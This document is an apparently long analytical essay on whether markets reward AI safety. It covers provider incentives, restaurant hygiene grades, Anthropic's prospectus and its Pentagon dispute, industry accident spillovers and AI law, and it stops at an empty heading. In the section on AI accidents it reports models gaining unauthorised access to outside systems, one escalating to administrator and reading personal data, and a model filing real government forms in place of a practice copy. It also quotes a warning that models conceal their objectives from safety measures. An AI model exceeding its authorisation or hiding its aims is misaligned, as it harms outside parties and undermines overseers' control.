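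Customers benefit from a delayed release if the developer uses the time to fix faults that would have hurt them. OpenAI probably spared its customers some trouble by holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. But when a developer delays a release to find out whether the model could help someone make a weapon, its customers have to wait while the public gets nearly all the benefit.

### A provider and its competing clients

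Even when customers gain from safety, the developer may not receive enough of the gain to justify the expense. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses this problem with a mathematical model of one AI provider and several competing client firms. Tsoy's example is travel agencies that use a chatbot to serve customers. The chatbot saves them money but sometimes makes costly mistakes, such as giving unqualified legal advice to someone who asks about cancelling a booking.

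The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then negotiates a fee with each client separately. Each client then decides how much safety training to add for its own use, and finally the clients compete for customers. At every step, each company maximises its own profit and anticipates the later steps.

A client's cost for each unit it sells is

*c* = *a* + *b* / *N*^β,

where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model and the other term is the cost of mistakes, which falls as the amount of useful safety data, *N*, grows. That amount is

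*N* = *k* + *n*^ρ,

where *k* is the client's own data and *n* is the provider's. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1, because a client's data fit its own business better. If ρ is 0.5, for example, 100 of the provider's training examples are worth ten of the client's.

Tsoy finds that clients generally spend more on safety than would maximise the whole industry's profits, because a firm that makes fewer mistakes takes sales from its competitors. If five clients offer moderately good substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), Tsoy's formulas imply that for every dollar one client gains by cutting its costs, the other four together lose about 57 cents. The client ignores their loss and keeps investing. But when consumers' gains are counted as well as industry profits, the same five clients spend slightly too little, and they would spend too much only if competition were more intense.

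The provider, by contrast, underinvests in safety training. Its training improves every client's product, but it pays for the training before it negotiates fees, and each client keeps part of the gain. Suppose the provider captures half of the gain and charges a fixed subscription, and ρ is 0.5. If clients also do some safety training themselves, the provider collects only a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry (0.5² = 0.25). The clients would all be better off if they jointly paid it to do more, but they can't arrange this because each negotiates separately.

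A shortfall in the provider's safety work doesn't necessarily make the products less safe. In Tsoy's model, each client aims for a certain total level of safety and makes up whatever the provider leaves out, so five travel agencies each pay for work that the provider could have done once. The products do become less safe when only the provider works on safety. That is probably the more realistic case for small companies, which can't retrain a model themselves.

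Two other results matter for competition between incumbents and entrants. A provider with more clients has reason to invest more in safety, since one round of training benefits them all, and this favours large established developers. A provider also invests more when it charges a subscription than when it charges by the token, and AI developers usually charge businesses by the token. By the same logic, a developer that publishes its model's weights and collects nothing from the companies that use them has hardly any commercial reason to make the model safer.

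Tsoy's assumptions favor safety. Clients bear the losses from mistakes, know how safe the model is, and lose no usefulness when it becomes safer. There is only one provider, so no competitor can copy its safety work or undercut its price. All four conditions effectively hold from the start, yet the provider may still invest too little in safety. Safety can therefore be a lasting advantage only if the developer can also charge for it.

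Tsoy's model covers everyday errors such as toxic replies and bad advice, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. Clients in the model care about safety because accidents cost them money. A catastrophe would mostly hurt people who are not clients, and could ruin both the clients and the provider, so the market reward for preventing one is probably even weaker.

### What restaurant hygiene grades did

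Restaurant customers also have trouble judging safety, since they can't see the kitchen. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. Within a month the county decided to make restaurants display their hygiene inspection results in the window. From January 1998, a score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80–89 a B and 70–79 a C.

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used this change to find out whether customers pay for hygiene once they can see it. They matched inspection results with the quarterly revenue of 13,544 restaurants, taken from tax records. Inspectors had been scoring restaurants for years, and before the cards went up, a change in a restaurant's score had no detectable effect on its revenue. Afterwards it did:

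| Grade on compulsory display | Change in revenue compared with before the cards |
|---|---|
| A | +5.7% |
| B | +0.7% |
| C | −1% |

For an average restaurant with sales of $260,000 a year, an A for hygiene was worth nearly $15,000. Jin and Leslie estimated that compulsory cards raised hygiene scores by 5.3%, after allowing for two changes in the scoring rules. In cities that let restaurants choose whether to display the card, scores rose by 3.9%. The difference is small, but some restaurants in those cities may have been preparing for compulsory display.

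Higher scores did not prove that food was safer, because inspectors might have become more lenient once a low grade could hurt a business. Jin and Leslie therefore looked at hospital records and found that admissions for food-related illness had fallen by 20%. This became the study's most famous result, but it is now in serious doubt. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) showed that a huge salmonella outbreak had hit southern California a few years before the cards appeared, and that illness was already falling across the region as the outbreak ended. Applying the original method to neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading produced the same "effect".

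In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) conceded that the fall in Los Angeles was not statistically significant compared with the rest of southern California. They suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. That is possible, but the outbreak explains the same pattern without any such effect. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and scores, so those still stand. The study is therefore good evidence that buyers reward visible safety, but only weak evidence that this made anyone safer.

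The cards may also have shortened the advantage they gave clean restaurants. By the end of 1998, about 70% of restaurants were scoring above 90, partly because of the new scoring rules. An A attracts more customers when the restaurant next door has a C than when nearly everyone has an A. Diners benefited, but restaurants that had always been clean stood out much less.

### An equivalent for AI models

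AI companies already receive grades, but these are a poor match for the card in the window. The Future of Life Institute grades companies, not individual models, and most of what it grades, such as whistleblower protection, makes no difference to a customer's next purchase. SaferAI, an organisation that rates how developers manage risk, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that Anthropic's valuation later rose by more than $900 billion. The low score didn't deter investors much, though the valuation might have risen further with a better one.

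A closer equivalent would grade each model on failures that cost its buyers money, such as how many times in 10,000 tasks an agent does something its user hasn't authorised. An outside body would have to run the tests and keep the questions secret. CAISI did much of this in 2025 when it tested models against hidden hostile instructions, though it published the results in a report rather than at the point of sale.

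Where buyers see a grade matters a good deal. *Digitizing Disclosure*, an experiment with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that showing hygiene scores on restaurants' Yelp pages cut customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants' pages cut those intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received a warning were less likely to receive another. This suggests showing AI models' safety scores next to their prices on marketplaces such as OpenRouter and Amazon Bedrock.

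Phillip Leslie, who co-wrote the hygiene study, warned that grade cards would not work everywhere (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005). Leslie gave the example of health insurers, where some customers want the lowest cost and others the best care, so one grade would mean different things to different people. Leslie added that insurers might change their behaviour to get the best grade even when the criteria were wrong for them. The same problems would arise with AI. A hospital and a game studio need protection against different mistakes, and developers already train their models to do well on public tests.

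Restaurant grading has had similar problems. *Fudging the Nudge*, which covers more than 700,000 inspections in ten places, found serious shortcomings in how the schemes worked in practice. Ho and colleagues mention that inspectors in New York differed so much that the grades were unreliable.

An AI model could also behave better in a test than in actual use. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". If the developer can't be sure how safe its own model is, a safety grade can't give customers much more certainty.

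### Safety in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October 2026, when it applied to sell shares to the public. A company has to tell investors what might hurt its business, so the document is a useful check on the idea that customers pay for safety. The cover page links Anthropic's legal form, a public benefit corporation, to its "commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility". Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects, and against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally elect a majority of the board.

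This structure allows Anthropic to spend money on safety that no customer pays for, but doesn't require it to spend any particular amount. The founders and employees together can also overrule the trust. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. Anthropic has money to spend. In the third quarter, its adjusted operating profit was about $1.8 billion, an 11% margin, and it had $131 billion in hand.

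About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's prospectus describe risks, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from one catastrophic incident. Insurers normally charge a careless company more, which gives it a reason to be careful, but they can't do that for a loss too large to insure.

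Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, criticizes Anthropic for writing at length about what could go wrong for shareholders but little about the dangers to everyone else, and wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public. Securities law requires only the prospectus for investors, so the omission is no sign of bad faith. But as in the $1,000 example, investors, like customers, hear mostly about losses that would affect them.

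It is harder to establish whether safety attracts customers, because Anthropic has sold highly capable models and a reputation for safety together, and its success could come from either. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* reports that higher productivity (55%) and lower costs (51%) were the leading measures of success in a survey of 820 AI platform decision-makers in the first half of 2026. These answers don't separate safety from capability, because an agent's expensive mistakes would reduce productivity and raise costs.

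Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, though its reputation for safety was much the same as before. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to OpenAI's Astra and partly to a safety measure, the data-retention rule. If customers had chosen Anthropic mainly for safety, a rival's better model should have mattered less. This is rough evidence from only one quarter, and some customers may have stayed because they trusted Anthropic.

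A better test could follow the design of the hygiene study. The restaurants and their food stayed largely the same when the cards appeared, so Jin and Leslie could attribute the change in revenue to the information. A model marketplace could similarly start displaying an independent safety score for every model and compare sales before and after. Until someone does this, the evidence that businesses pay for safety will consist mostly of statements by the companies that sell it.

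### A customer that objected to safety

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows that a customer can be aware of a safety measure and regard it as a defect. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

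Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what happened next, based on the court's opinion. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a "supply chain risk" under a 2018 law that lets the government exclude products from its systems on security grounds. Three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. President Trump had already told all federal agencies to stop using them.

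Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate laws. In August a judge in San Francisco ruled that the government had acted illegally because it wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the other law. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority held the department had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

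The majority's reasoning shows that the most marketable kind of safety is ambiguous. Businesses want a model that stays within its instructions, but those can come from both the developer and the customer. A customer who can't override the developer's limits may consider the model less dependable because of them. Most companies will never want anything that Anthropic prohibits, so the two sets of instructions rarely conflict for them. They did conflict for the Pentagon, which was paying for the model, while the restrictions stood to benefit other people, such as Americans whom the government might otherwise put under surveillance.

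The lost contract is small for Anthropic. Even if all $200 million had come in one year, it would have been about 0.3% of the company's annualized third-quarter revenue. Anthropic may lose more revenue from other customers, because the designation also restricts contractors' use of Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns investors of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay or cancel purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

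On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse judged a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). If Anthropic wins, a developer that refuses a military use will mainly risk losing the contract. If the ruling stands, the developer will also risk losing business from every company that works for the Pentagon.

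## Whether accidents punish the careless firm or the whole industry

Customers often can't tell how safe a model is until something goes wrong. A serious accident might show them which developer to avoid, much as a C hygiene grade in the window did for restaurants. It might also scare them away from all developers, including the careful ones.

The *penalty* of an accident is what the firm at fault loses, whether in customers, permits, fines or share price. The *spillover* is what its competitors lose because buyers distrust the whole industry, regulators write stricter rules for everyone or insurers charge more. The penalty gives a firm more reason to be careful than the spillover does, much more in fact, because a firm suffers from its competitors' accidents however careful it is.

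Careful competitors can also win customers from the firm at fault. Suppose ten firms have 100 customers each, and one of them causes an accident. It loses 60 customers: 40 switch to competitors and 20 give up the product. If the accident also scares off 5% of the competitors' 900 customers, the competitors lose 45 and gain 40, so they end up with 5 fewer customers even though the careless firm lost most of its business. If it scares off only 2%, they lose 18 and end up with 22 more.

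### Robotaxis

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The employee who was supposed to watch the road had been looking at a phone. Federal investigators also criticised Uber's safety procedures, and Uber had disabled the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests about a week after the crash. Uber resumed testing on a small scale that December, and two years later it handed its self-driving unit to a startup, Aurora, along with a $400 million investment. By then the pandemic had hurt Uber's main business and the company was trying to reduce its losses, so the crash was only part of the reason for its exit.

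Some of the damage spread to the rest of the industry. Toyota paused its own tests on American roads. In surveys by AAA, the American motoring association, the share of drivers afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% the following spring.

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her too, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later and accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Cruise later admitted to giving federal investigators a false report. In December 2024 General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis.

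Cruise's penalty was severe for an accident that injured one person, in large part because of the concealment. The accident had little effect on how regulators treated Waymo, Cruise's main competitor. Five months after the accident, California allowed Waymo to extend its paid service to Los Angeles and the San Francisco Peninsula.

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, now has a large robotaxi business, operating in 14 cities (Compton (2026), *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In September 2026 it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California, or about 357,000 a week, its busiest month in the state so far (Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). A month later it opened to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, where it had already carried hundreds of thousands of riders (Waymo's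 *From the road* (2026)).

Waymo also had patient funding and good technology, so caution may not explain all of this. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, and a company without a rich parent might not have been able to afford that for long. Argo AI, a self-driving company backed by Ford and Volkswagen, had no accident like Uber's or Cruise's, but it closed in 2022 when its backers stopped funding it.

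Money was not enough either, since Cruise had plenty of it until the accident. Most plausibly, caution helped Waymo keep its permits, while money and technology kept it in business long enough to benefit from them. Their contributions can't be measured separately, because building a car that avoids pedestrians takes both caution and engineering, and luck played a part too. Waymo's cars have also been in collisions, including one with a cyclist in San Francisco in February 2024, but the injuries were minor.

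### Airlines

ValuJet was a fast-growing American low-cost airline that relied heavily on outside contractors for maintenance. On 11 May 1996, one of its planes caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. The cargo hold contained old oxygen generators, which produce intense heat when activated, and a contractor had packed them without safety caps. Investigators blamed the contractor. They also blamed ValuJet, for failing to supervise it, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, for not requiring fire protection in such holds.

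The FAA grounded ValuJet in June and let it fly again at the end of September. The airline did not recover its reputation. In 1997 it merged with a smaller airline, AirTran, and took that airline's name. The new name limited the penalty, since passengers can't avoid an airline they no longer recognise. The FAA also made every airline install fire detectors and extinguishers in holds of that kind. This cost other airlines money, but it corrected a weakness they shared with ValuJet.

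ValuJet seems to confirm that low-cost airlines are less safe. The economist Nancy Rose found some support for a related idea in a 1990 study of 35 American airlines over three decades. Airlines with lower profits tended to have more accidents afterwards, and the link was clearest among smaller airlines. An airline short of money may postpone maintenance or hire less experienced staff. Bad management could also cause both low profits and accidents, although Rose adjusted for several differences between airlines.

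But Rose's finding concerns low profits, and a low-cost airline can be very profitable. Southwest, the original low-cost carrier, began flying in 1971 and did not lose a passenger in an accident until 2018. Ryanair and easyJet went decades without a fatal crash. These airlines save money by flying one or two types of aircraft, keeping the time between flights short and filling the seats, none of which requires skimping on maintenance. They must also meet the same safety rules as expensive airlines.

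For AI developers too, thin margins are a better warning sign of carelessness than low prices, so a price war could make accidents more likely at both incumbents and entrants.

### Chemicals after Bhopal

On 3 December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The American public knew the plant was Union Carbide's but blamed the whole chemical industry. Favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between companies. Insurers also became wary of anything connected with chemicals, even operations that posed no danger to the public.

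Michael Barnett and Andrew King measured both effects of an accident in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008). They searched newspapers for accidents at American chemical plants and refineries from 1980 to 2000, and kept 92 that had injured or killed someone and did not coincide with other major company news. They left out Bhopal because it was so extreme. For each accident, they compared share prices over the next five days with the prices predicted from the movement of the whole market, both for the firm at fault and for others among the 735 companies in their sample.

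| | Firm at fault | Competitor with a plant in the same branch of the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of share value after an accident with an average number of injuries | 1.4% | 0.15% |
| Further loss if an employee died | 2.6% | 0.83% |
| Total for a fatal accident | 4.0% | about 1% |

The firm at fault lost about four times as much as each competitor, but there are many competitors. In an industry of ten equal firms, a fatal accident would cost the firm at fault 4% of its value and the other nine about 1% each, which adds up to about 9% of one firm's value. A firm that considered only its own shareholders would therefore ignore more than two thirds of the industry's loss, as well as the harm to workers and neighbours. The competitors' losses are net of any sales they stood to win from the firm at fault, so investors expected the harm the accident did them to outweigh those gains.

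Before the Bhopal disaster, an average accident cost other firms in the same branch about 0.3% of their share value. Over the next five years the figure was about 1.1%, because Bhopal had made investors expect that even minor accidents would hurt all of them.

In other industries, too, one company's problems have hurt others. Barnett and King cite research finding that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more value than the company making the recall. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, shares in electrical utilities fell across the industry.

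### What the chemical industry's programme achieved

American chemical companies responded to their shared reputation with Responsible Care, a programme they launched in October 1989. The industry's trade association made it a condition of membership. It has ten guiding principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices, from pollution prevention to relations with neighbours. One of the association's board members called the programme's early approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In those years, members set their own targets and assessed their own progress, and the association expelled nobody for falling short.

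King and Lenox compared toxic emissions at members and non-members from the late 1980s to 1996. Companies that joined tended to pollute more than others in the same line of business. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and on some measures more slowly. The whole industry cut its emissions by nearly half, but membership didn't seem to be the reason. King and Lenox concluded that without penalties, companies could join to improve their reputation without making the effort to pollute less.

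Yet the programme does seem to have reduced the harm that one firm's accident did to others. Barnett and King found that the spillover from an average accident became negligible after the programme began. Spillover fell mainly for accidents at member firms, and both members and non-members benefited. Barnett and King suggest that openness was the reason. Member companies gave thousands of plant tours, warned neighbours about risks in advance and coordinated their response when something went wrong.

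The studies suggest that an industry can protect its reputation without its members becoming cleaner than other firms. But King and Lenox measured pollution, not accidents, so Responsible Care might have prevented some accidents that their study didn't detect. Barnett and King's model explains only 1–2% of the variation in share prices, which is normal for this kind of study, and they did not observe the outreach directly. They tested whether the spillover had shrunk because memories of Bhopal were fading, and found no significant evidence of it.

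Companies have an incentive to leave self-regulation to others, because the whole industry often suffers when it fails (Lenox, 2004, *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*).

The nuclear industry had more success after Three Mile Island. It set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants, and the institute had the backing of a government regulator that could close them. The institute twice passed its assessment of a member to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox cite a study that credits this system with greatly reducing the risk of accidents, but they caution that nuclear companies were few and faced little competition, so they had less to gain from cheating.

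AI developers are in a more competitive industry. Their White House accord provides for outside audits, which Responsible Care lacked at first, but it has no penalties either.

### What decided who paid

The difference between these cases seems to depend mostly on whether investigators could trace the cause to one firm, whether a regulator could stop that firm alone, and whether customers could switch to another.

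| Accident | Could investigators trace the cause? | Could a regulator stop one firm? | Could customers switch? | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Yes | Yes | Hardly relevant, as the car was on a test | Mostly Uber, with some public distrust of all self-driving cars |
| Cruise, 2023 | Yes, despite the concealment | Yes | Yes | Almost entirely Cruise |
| ValuJet, 1996 | Yes | Yes | Yes, until the airline changed its name | Mostly ValuJet, though every airline had to improve its cargo holds |
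| Bhopal, 1984 | Yes, but the public suspected other plants too | Only the plant itself; nobody vouched for the rest | Not the people living nearby | Union Carbide and the whole chemical industry |

An accident can hurt a whole industry even when its cause is traced to one company, as Bhopal shows. To limit the damage to that company, outsiders also need some reason to think that other companies don't have the same weakness. California gave the public such a reason when it suspended Cruise but let Waymo keep operating. No American body had certified chemical plants in a way that could reassure people after Bhopal.

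When investigators can't trace the cause, the whole industry may have to pay. Barnett and King give the example of toxic waste dumps. The US government couldn't determine which companies had filled them, so it charged all chemical producers a fee towards the clean-up.

Having a regulator doesn't guarantee that an accident will hurt only the firm responsible, either. The government licensed every American nuclear plant before Three Mile Island, but the accident still hurt the whole industry because many people concluded that the technology was dangerous, not just the company. Four cases are also too few to show how much each condition matters, and in three of them all the conditions more or less coincided.

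### AI accidents so far

Outsiders can often trace an AI accident to a developer if the developer runs the model itself. Philadelphia police, for example, said an Anthropic model had submitted a false tip in a homicide investigation (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). It is much harder to show that other developers' models wouldn't have done the same. After OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems, it emerged that four Anthropic models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests (Mills, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, 2026). One used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more passwords, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals of their own or tried to evade oversight. But buyers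 could reasonably conclude that the problem lies in the technology, as many people did about nuclear power after Three Mile Island.

OpenAI's accident brought it no obvious commercial penalty. In September the company limited the release of its Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that Anthropic, by contrast, promised customers that month that its safeguards would intervene 85% less often on medical and biology questions. Any customers who left OpenAI for Anthropic because of the accident were too few to prevent the slowdown in Anthropic's growth that quarter.

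An accident at Anthropic had a clearer spillover. The company had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

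The White House told all AI developers to disclose incidents immediately and to move quickly to repair any harm. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) attributes this more active stance to Anthropic's reports. One company's accident thus led to a duty for every developer. That duty is easier to meet for a developer that already investigates its own incidents than for one that would prefer not to know about them, so this particular spillover may favour careful developers.

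Whether accidents hurt the careless firm depends largely on how firms that report them are treated. Suppose two developers each have 20 incidents a year. The careful one detects and reports 80% of them and the careless one 20%, so the public hears of 16 incidents at the careful company and four at the careless one. If customers and regulators punish reported incidents, they will punish the careful company more. California avoided this problem in Cruise's case by penalising concealment as well as the accident. The same approach in AI would work only if someone outside the company could discover what it had left out of its reports.

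The American government can act against a single AI developer, as it did with its export control on Anthropic's Fable. Large customers can also switch developers. By mid-June, about three months after declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk, the Pentagon had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows off the company's models, according to a statement quoted by Fortune. That declaration is the harshest action the government has taken against one American developer, but it punished Anthropic for refusing to drop its restrictions, which is a form of caution, rather than for an accident.

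Anthropic warns in its prospectus that "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI" could damage the industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's own models do no harm (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Companies list almost every imaginable risk in a prospectus, so the warning is little evidence of how likely this is, but it does fit the chemical industry's experience.

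### Models that nobody can recall

Open-weight models do worse on all three conditions. Suppose a criminal downloads one, removes its safeguards and uses it to attack a hospital's computers. The developer has no record of the conversation because the model ran on the criminal's own machine. Investigators may never learn which model it was, and if they do, the developer can say that the criminal altered it.

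A regulator can't withdraw the model the way California withdrew Cruise's permits. It could order American hosting companies to stop offering the model, which would take it away from most businesses. But private copies, including the criminal's, would keep working, and the developer may be in another country.

Customers can easily switch after an accident, but losing them would hardly hurt a developer that earns nothing from most copies of its model. Amazon, the developer of Ergo, has much more to lose than a small foreign laboratory because it has other businesses to protect and can be held liable in American courts.

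If nobody can punish the developer, more of the reaction is likely to fall on other developers, though not necessarily equally. Businesses might move from open-weight models to closed ones, which would benefit the leading closed developers. They might also become more cautious about AI in general. The public distinguished poorly between chemical companies and may distinguish no better between types of AI model.

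### Harms too large to punish

A company can't pay more in penalties than it has. Union Carbide paid $470 million in 1989 to settle the claims over Bhopal. If all of that had gone to the families of the dead, it would have come to between $47,000 and $157,000 per death, depending on the estimated death toll, with nothing left for the many thousands of injured. The company remained independent until 2001.

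An AI catastrophe could be far larger. Suppose one causes $1 trillion of damage. A developer worth $1 trillion could in principle lose that much, while an entrant worth $20 billion could lose at most 2% of the damage. The threat of punishment would therefore restrain the entrant much less, even if courts and regulators treated both alike. This favours the less cautious entrant on the most serious risks, because it can save on precautions while others bear nearly all of the possible loss.

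A catastrophe that ruined every developer, as in Gan's model of the AI race, would hurt careful firms as much as the firm that caused it. Careful firms would gain nothing from their caution, and there might be no functioning court or market to distinguish them from careless ones.

Penalties can still change behaviour after smaller accidents. Cruise lost its permits after injuring one person, long before robotaxis were common enough to injure thousands. Early penalties could make AI developers more careful before their models become more dangerous, if small failures have the same causes as large ones. That is plausible for an agent that ignores the limits of its task, but less so for a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, because the first visible failure could be a catastrophe.

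## Laws, liability and purchasing rules

Customers pay mainly for safety that benefits them, and an accident caused by a careless developer often hurts careful ones too. Governments can change these incentives. Suppose a developer would save $10 million a year by skipping proper tests and safeguards. Four kinds of rule could make doing so unprofitable.

- A minimum standard forbids the saving. It works only if the expected penalty is larger than the saving, so if a regulator catches one offender in five, the fine has to exceed $10 million / 0.2 = $50 million.
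- Liability makes the seller or buyer pay for harm to outsiders. The company that turned down a $1,000 safeguard because it bore only 20% of the loss would buy it if it had to pay for the whole loss.
- Disclosure leaves the developer free to skip the tests, but customers find out.
- A purchasing rule closes off customers. If the government and its contractors bring the developer $15 million a year in profit and will buy only tested models, skipping the tests costs more than it saves.

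### What the law already requires

The European Union's AI Act (2024) imposes the broadest duties. Since August 2025, companies that offer new general-purpose models in the EU have had to document them, give information to businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

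Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter pace, 3% of annual turnover would be about $2 billion.

US states have legislated ahead of the federal government. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new frontier model, and to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, equal to about eight minutes of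 Anthropic's revenue. A fine that small would not deter a developer that saved $10 million by breaking the law, although the publicity might.

SB 53 requires each large developer to write its own safety plan, and California can penalise a developer that breaks its plan. The law sets no minimum level of safety for models. It gives the state some power to enforce promises that used to be voluntary, but it also rewards vagueness, because a plan that promises little is hard to break. A developer can also weaken its plan, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its promise to pause, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

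Liability rules have made less progress. California's governor vetoed an earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the three state bills that followed all dropped some of its most controversial provisions, including liability for developers.

Europe will soon go further with its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product, so people can claim for injury, damaged property or lost data without proving that the maker was negligent. It doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for the software's defects. This makes a free model somewhat less attractive to a business that could instead use one from a developer it could sue.

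### Who is exempt

Lawmakers usually exempt small developers because the costs of compliance weigh most heavily on them. Some exemptions also suit cheap, less cautious entrants.

Several laws depend on how much computing a developer used for training. California's SB 53 applies above 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5 and Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ to train Kimi K2.5. If these estimates are right, both models fall below California's threshold, and Kimi K2.5 also falls below the EU's, though it was almost as capable as GPT-5. Moonshot could have used 17 times as much computing without reaching California's threshold.

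A computing threshold tends to miss followers, especially those that distil a leader's models, though entrants' newer and larger models may well have crossed the thresholds. The EU can also designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold, which is a useful safeguard if officials test such models promptly.

The second common threshold is revenue. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a federal discussion draft used the same figure, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Revenue is a poor measure of an open-weight model's reach. If a model earns hosting companies $1 billion and its developer $100 million, the developer counts as small. Amazon and Alibaba do not count as small, because they have large businesses outside AI.

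The EU also excuses open-source models from some of the documentation duties, but not if they pose systemic risk. That condition keeps the most capable open models under the safety rules.

A threshold based on what a model can do would fit the danger better than one based on computing power or revenue, but someone would have to test every plausible model, including those whose developers don't cooperate. Open weights make this testing easier for regulators because anyone can download the models. CAISI has already tested open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot.

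### Proposals in Congress

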